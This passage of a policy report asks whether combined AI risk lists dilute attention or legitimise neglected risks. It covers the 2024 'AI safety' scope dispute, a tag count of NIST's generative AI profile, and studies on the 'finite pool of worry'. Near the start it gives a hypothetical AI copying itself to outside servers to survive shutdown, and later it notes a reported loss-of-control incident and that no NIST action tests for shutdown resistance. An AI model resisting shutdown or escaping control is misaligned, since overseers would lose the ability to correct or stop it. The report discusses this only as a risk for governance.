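# Whether combined AI risk lists dilute attention or legitimize neglected risks

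## What a combined AI risk list is, and the two claims made about it

Governments, standards bodies and companies publish lists of the harms AI might cause. A combined list is a single framework that covers both harms people already suffer, such as algorithmic discrimination, and possible disasters, such as someone building a weapon with an AI system's help. Drafters have to decide whether biased loan decisions and bioweapons belong in the same framework, and compliance officers then have to divide limited staff among the entries. Critics think combined lists spread attention and effort so thinly that the worst risks get too little of either. Defenders think they give catastrophic risks official recognition and present harms enforceable rules.

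Present harms are those already on record, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and abusive imagery. In its 2024 findings, *AI Safety*, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which Congress created to advise the US president, gives the example of self-driving cars that fail to recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians.

Catastrophic risks are possible events of very large scale. Some involve CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns in its *AI x Bio Statement* (2025) that malicious actors could use AI agents to help develop harmful biological agents. Other catastrophic risks involve loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto outside servers and keep running after its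 operators try to switch it off.

The boundary between the two categories is a bit untidy because they differ in both how well documented the harm is and how large it is. A small loss of control can be documented long before a large one. The newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, has already run a headline about a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI.

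### Being on a list and being acted on

The weakest kind of list is an inventory, which only names risks. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), for example, opens with risks ranging from unintended bias in decision-making algorithms to effects on job markets, privacy, civil liberties and global security. These are an advisory panel's findings, and a company could ignore them without breaking any rule.

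Voluntary guidance adds suggested actions to a risk list. In July 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. They include information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, false output, leaks of personal data, carbon emissions and harmful bias, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024). According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), the profile proposes actions that fit an organization's goals and priorities, so the organization can skip entries it doesn't care about.

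The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) suggests that companies that adopt the practices recommended in NIST's voluntary guidance may be able to rely on them as a defence against later claims of negligence, bias or intellectual property infringement. Because people can already sue over bias but not yet over an engineered pandemic, a firm that follows the guidance mainly for legal cover has a reason to start with present harms.

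A binding duty obliges someone to act on the listed risks and gives an authority the power to check. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms to assess a set of listed risks or face fines. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is between guidance and a binding duty, because companies choose whether to sign it, but those that do must always assess four specified systemic risks.

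A risk can be widely recognized and still get little work. Bias is among the most familiar entries on AI risk lists, yet NAIAC reported in May 2024 that 86% of generative AI evaluations looked at what a system can do, rather than how people interact with it or what it does to society. NAIAC counts tests for bias and discrimination among the neglected kind. The figure doesn't measure the money or staff time spent on each evaluation, and it doesn't establish that any list caused the gap. Still, it gives drafters reason to doubt that adding a line about bias will lead to testing.

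### The 2024 dispute over the scope of "AI safety"

An earlier form of the argument about combined lists was a dispute over what the term "AI safety" covers. On 5 March 2024, NAIAC held an online public meeting to examine concepts and methods for advancing AI safety, according to its agenda (NAIAC, 2024). Three days later, Albergotti (2024) reported in the Semafor article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the term had expanded to include human extinction, algorithmic bias and complaints that image generators weren't diverse enough. He noted that the mandate of the newly created US AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

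Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with AI are projects that need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, made a milder request for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. Yudkowsky also guessed that people in the AI bias field were broadening the term to kill off work against extinction. The only support he gave for this guess was that most people in that field have been scornful of extinction risk.

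Albergotti leaned towards separate names. He asked readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects US workers from physical harm, also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, ensure that products are safe and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession has the capacity to handle every effect of AI, he wrote. He also worried, as did an attendee at the NAIAC meeting, that grouping work against bioweapons, which few people oppose, with content moderation, which many do, could lead conservatives to call all of it "woke AI".

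The OSHA comparison is weaker than it looks. OSHA can leave out workplace discrimination because the United States has another agency for it, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. If a drafter takes bias off an AI list, another body may or may not handle it. An agency also isn't a list, since several agencies can divide one list among themselves. There may still be a worry about capacity, but it is then about staffing, which can be counted.

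Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the opposite had happened. She said academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams had first defined the field broadly, and the UK's AI Safety Institute then tried in late 2023 to narrow it to technical problems in future advanced systems. US policy had stayed broad. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, quotes the speech Nelson had in mind, in which Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Nelson also defended a broad scope on its merits. Lazar and Nelson (2023) had argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that only a sociotechnical approach, one that studies a technology together with the institutions around it, can limit both current and potential dangers.

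Nelson also answered the political worry by pointing out that concerns about young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers have some support in both parties. Her reply is fair but incomplete, because her examples leave out the diversity of generated images, the item the critics complained about.

Neither camp has a clear historical claim to the word "safety". Fearnley and Habli compare its use in AI with its meaning in safety science, and argue that it has expanded to include both systemic injustice and existential risk. If they are right, extinction researchers and bias researchers are both new to the term. Someone drafting a combined list can probably ignore this history, because what the word used to mean doesn't affect whether listing two risks together takes attention away from either.

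Two months after the meeting, NAIAC sided with Nelson. It called AI safety "expansive", included both bias and CBRN catastrophes in it, and advised the US institute to cover the whole range. *AI Safety* also reports the view of two expert witnesses that the evidence for catastrophic risk was largely speculative at the time. That judgement is more than two years old, but it shows that an official text can include a catastrophic risk while giving readers reason to take it less seriously. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a more philosophical treatment, defends a similarly broad conception, on which a research project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause.

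The complaint about lost attention has always come from more than one camp. After researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, volunteers who had collected the signatures wrote in TIME that the most common objection they heard was that it distracted from present harms. AlgorithmWatch, which works mostly on current harms, similarly argues in its *Position Paper* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) receives outsized attention while existing models already need governing. A test for dilution therefore has to look at what happens to both kinds of risk.

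### Where the disputants stand now

Yudkowsky's position has not changed. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence, he and Soares object to using job losses, deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism to introduce the risk of extinction. One reason they give is that the remedies differ, since a good response to deepfakes does nothing about a race to build superintelligence. They grant that the issues overlap somewhat and that pointing this out could win support. Much of their evidence comes from Soares's own conversations in Washington. In one, an elected official responded to talk of AI-assisted terrorists by saying that superintelligence frightened him more.

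However, they object to hiding the extinction risk behind a more familiar one, and a combined list with a plain entry for loss of control doesn't hide it. Only their argument about remedies applies to lists. If two entries need quite different measures, a single duty worded to cover both may not work for either.

Aguirre's Future of Life Institute has changed its practice. In the autumn of 2025 it published a statement on a single issue, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which appeared in March 2026, has more than thirty principles. They include the same prohibition and a ban on designing AI systems so that they can control weapons of mass destruction, but also cover child protection, data privacy and developers' liability. The institute's own copy carries the date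 of a January meeting in New Orleans. According to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre opened that meeting.

The declaration is a combined list by any ordinary reading. It doesn't quite contradict what Aguirre said in 2024, since each principle names its own concern, as he had asked. But an organization whose mission is to prevent extreme risks evidently now sees some advantage in listing them alongside other concerns.

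None of the declaration's principles mentions algorithmic bias, which people were fighting about in 2024. Discriminatory outcomes come up only in a supplement by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the US trade union federation. The signatories include Steve Bannon, who served in the Trump White House, and Susan Rice, who served in the Obama White House. The drafters may have dropped algorithmic bias because it would have split this coalition, but the declaration's text can't confirm that, and perhaps nobody proposed including it.

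Nelson's statements on scope date from 2023 and 2024, when the White House shared her view. It is unclear whether she would still use the word "safety" to cover everything.

### What evidence could contradict either claim

Dilution means a fall in the amount of attention or effort given to one risk because other risks share its list. Suppose a company has ten people testing for biological misuse, and a new list adds bias. If the company keeps the same ten people and splits them evenly between the two risks, biological misuse is diluted because it now has five testers. If the company instead grows the team to 24 and splits it evenly, biological misuse isn't diluted, because its testers increase from ten to twelve even though its share of the team halves.

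A minister who reads about bias, privacy and bioweapons in one sitting might be less worried about bioweapons afterward than one who reads about bioweapons alone. An experiment that gives people one version or the other could contradict this if both groups end up equally worried about bioweapons.

A manager can stay just as worried about a risk and still have too few staff to work on it, so the dilution claim has to be tested in organizations by comparing budgets, hours and numbers of tests before and after a list grows. If work on the original risk holds steady or increases, the claim fails for that organization.

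Dilution could also weaken the wording of the duties. Negotiators who must agree on every entry may settle for the weakest duty they all accept, such as a duty to "consider" each risk, whereas a separate rule on bioweapons might have required a test before release. A tiered list, a combined list that attaches stronger duties to some risks than to others, would be a counterexample if the stronger duties matched what a separate rule would have contained.

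The opposing claim, that combined lists legitimize neglected risks, also means different things for different kinds of risk. For catastrophic risks, the promised gain is official recognition in texts, duties, budgets and staff. An entry for loss of control that never receives a budget or any staff, or that disappears at the next change of government, would be evidence against this.

For present harms, a combined list is supposed to provide an enforcement hook, meaning a listed duty that an authority can invoke to demand information, order changes or impose a fine. It would count against this claim if no authority ever used the duty, or if the successful cases all rested on older discrimination or privacy law, since the list would then have added nothing.

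Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, helped coordinate the declaration. He hopes that action on present harms will lead to action on catastrophic risks. In TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, he identifies child safety as the source of political pressure most likely to produce mandatory testing before release, which could later expand to broader risks. A testing rule for chatbots that still covered only children's safety many years later would be a poor result for him.

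The same list can both dilute attention and legitimize neglected risks. A government might include CBRN risks in an official list for the first time, and a company that already had a biosecurity team might respond to the longer list by moving half of that team to other risks on it.

Each claim also needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can decide the answer. Polling on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s page found that 73% of likely US voters want children protected from manipulative AI and 69% want superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The two causes seem compatible, but without a second group of voters asked only about superintelligence, we can't tell whether pairing the ban with child protection raised or lowered support for it.

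A drafter's realistic alternative to a combined list might be separate instruments for present harms and catastrophic risks. The United States had something like this in 2024, with the AI Bill of Rights addressing present harms and SB 1047, a California bill, addressing catastrophic harm. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the two rest on incompatible definitions of safety. The AI Bill of Rights was never binding, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Where the alternative is no list at all, including a risk on a combined list may still be an improvement, even if few people are assigned to work on it.

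This report first counts the actions that NIST's profile recommends for each risk, since the text would show any dilution of duties. It then reviews experiments and records on how readers and organizations respond when someone adds a risk. Direct evidence from AI is scarce there, so the report next covers industrial safety and agencies with several mandates. It then uses the Digital Services Act to test enforcement, and the EU Code of Practice to test whether catastrophic risks can carry a stronger duty than other risks on the same list. Finally, it checks whether official standing outlasted a change of government, before turning to the choice between one list, a tiered list and separate lists.

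## Counting what a combined list asks for: NIST's Generative AI Profile

Whether a combined list spreads effort thin depends partly on the actions it recommends, which readers can check in the text. NIST's Generative AI Profile is well suited to this check because NIST linked every suggested action to at least one named risk. The final version is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, which has the same main title as the broader 2023 framework it supplements.

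The twelve risks are:

- CBRN information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false output that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization (homogenization means output that is too uniform)
- human-AI configuration, which includes people relying too much on a system or becoming attached to it
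- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security, which covers both attacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic images of child sexual abuse
- value chain and component integration, which covers badly vetted data, models and software from third parties

The order is alphabetical, so CBRN's place at the top means nothing.

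NIST puts the actions in tables under the four functions of its broader framework (govern, map, measure and manage). Each row has an identifier, an action and one or more risk tags. For example, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under Govern 1.3. In it, NIST suggests that organizations prepare a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models. It has two tags, CBRN and information security. Another action, about using a purpose-built testing environment, has seven tags.

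### How many actions there are

The final tables contain 212 actions, with 58 under govern, 39 under map, 72 under measure and 43 under manage. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the number at over 400 in its advisory on the final version.

The larger figure may come from the draft that NIST released in April 2024 under the same title, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The draft's action section took up about 52 pages, compared with 35 in the final text, and NIST asked readers whether it could combine or condense some actions. The numbering of the draft's actions also suggests a longer list. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) cite a twelfth action under Govern 4.2, which has three in the final text, and a sixteenth under Measure 2.7, which now has nine.

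It is therefore plausible that the draft had more than 400 actions, but these clues don't prove it. If the draft had as many actions per page as the final text, its total would be only about 315. The law firm may have counted tags instead, since the final text has 430 of them.

### Each risk's share

There are two reasonable ways to turn the tags into shares. One is to count every tag fully, so that GV-1.3-003 adds one to CBRN and one to information security. This makes sense if a single activity can serve several risks at once. If the people doing the work have to split their time among risks, it makes sense to divide each action among its tags instead, so that GV-1.3-003 adds half to each.

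NIST doesn't publish these shares, so they come from a hand count of the final tables. The count leaves out one tag, "Civil Rights violations", because it matches none of the twelve risks.

| Risk | Tags | Share, counting every tag fully | Share, dividing each action | Actions with no other tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 73 | 17.0% | 20.2% | 24 |
| Human-AI configuration | 58 | 13.5% | 15.9% | 17 |
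| Harmful bias or homogenization | 57 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 13 |
| Information security | 51 | 11.9% | 12.5% | 11 |
| Value chain and component integration | 36 | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10 |
| CBRN information or capabilities | 31 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 0 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 31 | 7.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Data privacy | 29 | 6.7% | 5.1% | 2 |
| Intellectual property | 28 | 6.5% | 5.1% | 1 |
| Confabulation | 18 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4 |
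| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | 14 | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0 |
| Environmental impacts | 4 | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3 |

If the twelve risks had equal shares, each would have 8.3%. CBRN is a little below that if every tag counts fully, and well below it if each action is divided among its tags, because every action tagged CBRN also has at least one other tag. Harmful bias and information security are above an equal share on both counts. CBRN's share on the divided count is about the same as intellectual property's.

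Critics of combined lists could fairly quote that comparison, but the rest of the table is less helpful to them. Obscene and abusive content, a present harm, also has no action to itself and gets a smaller share than CBRN on both counts. Carbon emissions were one of the extra burdens in Albergotti's OSHA comparison, but the whole environmental entry accounts for four of the 430 tags, so deleting it would free up almost nothing.

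The large share for information integrity probably reflects the working group's agenda and has little to do with how serious disinformation is. NIST explains that the group looked at four topics: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracking where content came from and who has changed it). The suggested actions mainly address those topics, and those on provenance are usually tagged information integrity. A working group with a different agenda could have produced quite different shares from the same twelve risks.

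### The effective number of priorities

A single figure can summarize how evenly a list spreads its text. To get the effective number of priorities, square each risk's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₂²)

Here s₁ is the first risk's share as a fraction, s₂ is the second's, and so on. The result is 12 if twelve risks have equal shares, and 1 if one risk has every tag. With two risks at 90% and 10%, it is about 1.2, because the smaller one adds little. Political scientists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

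NIST's profile scores 9.3 if every tag counts fully and 8.2 if each action is split among its tags. Its actions are spread about as widely as if eight or nine risks had equal shares, so readers could not conclude from the number of actions alone that NIST wanted them to concentrate on two or three risks.

The effective number does not depend on which risk has which share. If CBRN and information integrity swapped their tags, CBRN would have the largest share in the profile, but the effective number would still be 9.3. The number can help a drafter notice that a list has no clear priorities, but the drafter still needs the individual shares to see whether the right risks rank highest.

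### Why a small share doesn't prove dilution

A risk's share of the text can fall without any dilution. If NIST deleted harmful bias from the profile, CBRN's share of the tags would rise from 7.2% to 8.3%, but the profile would still have the same 31 CBRN actions. The number of actions and their wording matter more than the share, and the fair comparison is with the actions a document about CBRN alone would have included.

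The critics have a better case on wording. Only eight of the 31 CBRN actions mention CBRN or weapons in their text. Most of the others are general measures, such as setting minimum thresholds before release or asking communities which uses are unacceptable. One of the eight is to check training data for bias, copyright infringement, privacy violations, obscenity, extremism, violence and CBRN information. A copyright lawyer probably can't recognize a dangerous laboratory protocol, so a company would have to split that action among people with different expertise. This is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares raised about risks that need different remedies. A separate document on CBRN would probably have been more specific.

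However, some of the most demanding actions in the profile are tagged CBRN. They include a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk, and protection for employees who report dangers to public safety. NIST also suggests involving national security professionals when a system may pose national security risks. Combining risks in one list evidently doesn't have to weaken the actions it recommends, at least when those actions are voluntary and companies have no reason to fight them.

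Fourteen of the 31 CBRN actions are also tagged with harmful bias. One is a policy of having independent evaluators assess models in a depth that matches the risk. A company that sets up this policy because of bias has done some of the administrative work it would need for CBRN, though it will have to find different evaluators. In the divided count, this overlap is a loss to CBRN, which may be too pessimistic.

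The actions also require very different amounts of work. Writing terms of service, which a lawyer could do in days, counts as one action. So does a test plan for CBRN capabilities, which could require specialists and repeated tests over a model's life. One bias action includes field tests with different groups of users, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) and a choice of statistical fairness measures. Anyone using a count like this to set a budget would first need to estimate what each action would cost.

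The count also combines actions meant for different users. NIST notes that actions suited to developers may not suit deployers, the organizations that use someone else's system. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot usually has no training data to screen for pathogen information, so the list that applies to it is shorter and has a different balance. A drafter who knows who will use a list should repeat the count for each kind of user.

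Finally, the tags contain no information about how many hours any company spent on an action, or whether any company took it at all.

### Loss of control is missing

Loss of control isn't among NIST's twelve risks, although a combined list is supposed to give catastrophic risks an official place. NIST says it focused on risks with existing empirical evidence and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI).

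The text moved further from loss of control during revision. NIST added a sentence excluding speculative risks to a paragraph that had no such sentence in the April draft. It also revised the definition of human-AI configuration, removing mentions of AI systems with misaligned goals and systems that behave deceptively.

CBRN stayed on the list even though NIST described it largely as a future problem. In July 2024, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. That finding is about models available at the time and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. CBRN probably stayed because researchers had already run experiments on biological misuse, which gave NIST evidence to cite, even if it was reassuring. If NIST applied its test this way, a catastrophic risk can get onto an evidence-based list once people have studied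 it, before anyone has shown that it is large.

NIST left room for future versions of the profile to add risks as evidence appears, so a later version could add loss of control. A revision would have to consider evidence like the loss-of-control incident at OpenAI that the Future of Life Institute's newsletter reported. An exclusion that was defensible in 2024 can stay in place after it is out of date, even if no one has decided to keep it.

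Some actions that would belong in a loss-of-control entry appear in the tables anyway, mostly under information security. NIST suggests protocols for deactivating systems, criteria for deciding when to do so, and procedures for escalating incidents that meet those criteria. But none of the 212 actions involves testing whether a system would evade or resist being turned off, which is what someone worried about loss of control would most want to know.

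### Listing doesn't imply equal weight

NIST doesn't ask organizations to split their effort equally among the twelve risks on its list, as predicted in the simplest version of the dilution argument. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and says organizations may wish to allocate resources according to severity and likelihood. In one action, NIST suggests keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks. In the heading over the first group of measurement actions, it calls for starting with the most significant ones.

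A developer of advanced models could therefore spend half its safety budget on CBRN and still follow the profile. A developer could also spend nothing on CBRN because it had decided that the likelihood was close to zero. The profile has no scale for comparing a very unlikely catastrophe with a common but smaller harm, such as bias in a hiring tool, so each organization has to choose its own.

So the profile's flexibility weakens the simple claims on both sides, because listing CBRN with eleven other risks neither forces a company to neglect it nor requires the company to address it.

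### What GovAI's researchers asked for

Murray and colleagues sent their comments in May 2024, in a personal capacity. They called the draft a commendable first step but thought it had too many actions with too little order among them. NIST had marked some headings as "foundational", apparently to show readers where to begin. Because the label applied to most headings, and to every action under them, Murray and colleagues found that it still left several hundred foundational actions.

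They proposed marking each action as core or non-core, which would have partly divided the list into tiers. They wanted NIST to sort actions by how mature an organization would have to be to carry them out, since many AI developers had no internal audit function and hadn't decided how much risk they would tolerate. They also suggested separating actions that rely on established methods, such as feedback forms, from those that depend on immature technology, such as some kinds of watermarking.

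In the same comments, Murray and colleagues also suggested adding six risks: labor automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure (many systems failing in the same way), loss of control and election interference. That would have made eighteen entries and cut each risk's share, if all were weighted equally, from 8.3% to 5.6%. Adding these risks is compatible with their request for a core label only if the label is used to set priorities, because a longer list without priorities would have worsened the problem they complained about.

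They also questioned whether all twelve entries were risks. In their view, badly vetted components are better described as a driver of other risks, since bad data does harm by making something else go wrong. They noted that overlapping entries make it harder to give each risk an owner, a named person who answers for managing it. A useful check for drafters, which takes less work than counting tags, is to ask who would own each entry. If nobody can say, the entry probably needs rewriting.

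NIST's final text meets some of these requests:

- It is much shorter than the draft appears to have been.
- It suggests considering a staged release, in which a developer makes a model available gradually. The phrasing is very close to that of Murray and colleagues, who had found nothing on the subject in the draft.
- It includes mechanisms to protect whistleblowers, where the draft had only mentioned fitting AI policies into existing whistleblower policies.
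- It suggests a process for identifying emergent risks.
- It moves hate speech out of the bias entry and into the entry on dangerous content, which leaves bias closer to the narrower risk they had recommended.
- It offers an optional grouping of the risks in a footnote, although NIST based this partly on a UK-commissioned scientific report rather than on any of the three groupings they had proposed.

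It is hard to say how much of this GovAI caused. NIST had asked for advice on grouping risks and condensing actions, and others commented too. The staged-release wording is the best sign of GovAI's direct influence.

The final text has no core label and no maturity levels. None of the six proposed risks became an entry, although existing entries cover parts of some of them. Information integrity includes disinformation, for instance, and the discussion of homogenization covers many products failing together because they rely on the same model. No entry covers any part of loss of control. Requests to change the list's structure, by ranking its actions or widening its scope, mostly failed, while requests for particular actions were more successful. People commenting on a future list might want to include exact wording for the actions they care about, even if they also comment on its structure.

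### The profile's status in 2026

NIST catalogues the profile as Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. It was still hosting the profile when it updated the web record on 8 April 2026, despite political demands to revise the broader framework. The record still gives July 2024 as the creation date, and the document itself may not have changed. The profile's status in late 2026 is not established, so anyone citing these counts should give the July 2024 date and check for a newer version.

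## Does adding a risk take attention and effort from the others?

Once an organization adopts a list like NIST's, adding a risk could make readers worry less about the older ones or leave staff less time for them. Researchers have run experiments on worry about AI risks. A well-known economic model covers staff time, but nobody has fitted it to an AI company.

### Concern about present harms after reading about extinction

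In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. Their "existential" and "immediate" risks correspond roughly to catastrophic risks and present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts, all on one theme: catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

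Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Headlines about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms. The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results would probably have looked significant by chance.

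| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

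Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42 in impact ratings in May is evidence for distraction, but it just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Impact ratings rose slightly in the larger June study, and the reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. However, the studies differed in that each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all of the statements in June.

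In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That summary is fair, and more careful than the paper's title. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and cites the study as support for the general rule in its title. For worries to be complements, reading about catastrophe would have to raise concern about present harms, and only the February study clearly showed that.

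The experiments are less informative about combined lists than they first seem, because no participant read about both kinds of risk together, as readers of a combined list do. Participants could also give every risk a nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but their article focuses on the ratings.

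Yudkowsky worries that bias and deepfakes crowd out concern about extinction, while Hoes and Gilardi test the reverse hypothesis, that concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms. One of their groups read only about present harms, and their data are public, so it would be easy and useful to check whether that group became less concerned about catastrophe.

### The finite pool of worry

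According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis in the 1990s, before the argument about AI, to explain swings in environmental concern. Most tests of it concern climate change.

COVID-19 was an unusually strong test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one, because it was frightening and reached almost everyone at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change is didn't change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point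 scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

Public discussion changed far more. In the same study, the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it took hold. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link shared on Facebook in the United States and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. It recovered for a while that autumn, when wildfires were breaking records.

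Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it didn't. They suggest that attention may be finite, but find limited evidence that worry is.

Paying less attention to a risk can be reasonable. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* distinguishes running out of worry from "rational prioritization", in which people compare several threats and deliberately put one first. Someone who stopped posting about glaciers in March 2020 may have been right to put the pandemic first. A drop in attention to one entry on a list of AI risks is therefore a problem only if the entry deserved the attention it lost.

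Worries may also affect each other unequally. In *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, Sotis (2023) applied equations that biologists developed for competing species and for predators and their prey to surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019. Growing concern about the economy often reduced concern about the environment, while growing concern about the environment often raised concern about the economy. Sotis proposes a pyramid with everyday worries at the base and environmental worries at the top, where the other worries grow at their expense.

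If AI risks follow this pattern, present harms such as job losses would sit near the base and loss of control near the top. Hoes and Gilardi would then have tested the direction in which displacement is less likely, and their reassuring result wouldn't tell us whether present harms displace concern about loss of control. This is a guess by analogy, since Sotis's data don't cover AI.

An experiment by Genschel, Limberg and Seelkopf comes closer to a combined list. They asked 21,000 people in 17 European countries about a tax on fossil fuels, according to *Climate policy* from LMU, Seelkopf's university in Munich. A reminder of the climate crisis raised support by 12 percentage points, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers also mentioned COVID-19 and Russian military aggression. This is probably the best result critics of combined lists could cite, because mentioning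 other threats weakened support for a costly measure, and catastrophic AI risks may need costly measures. However, AI lists usually add other AI risks, and the rules for those might use the same agency or test as the rules for the original risk, whereas a fuel tax does nothing about an invasion.

Other studies have found worries rising together. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, about 56% were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those reporting relatively little impact. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high concern were 2.35 times as high in the first group. A single survey can't establish that the war caused the concern, and people who choose the most extreme answer to one question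 may simply tend to do so on the next. The conference abstract *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* describes a before-and-after comparison in which fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 EU member states during 2022.

These studies offer little support for the claim that a reader who learns about bias will stop fearing bioweapons. Critics have a stronger case that adding a risk reduces attention to the others and willingness to accept costs. Even there, a list should have smaller effects than a pandemic, which is a far bigger shock than an extra line in a framework. However, studies of the 2008 recession had found that it did displace climate concern, so Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many Britons' worries by 2020. Few people have worried about loss of control for that long, so their concern about it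 might be easier to displace.

### From public concern to agendas and budgets

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Hoes and Gilardi's result rests on survey responses, which leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The complaint about distraction often concerned these institutional effects. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the UK House of Lords warned about apocalyptic fears because it worried they would distract policymakers.

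A much-cited 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, but concedes that someone has to choose because time and money are limited.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to state the distraction argument so that people can check it. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future systems. A further premise is that these effects, if they exist, distract from the harms of today's AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether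 it would distract anyone.

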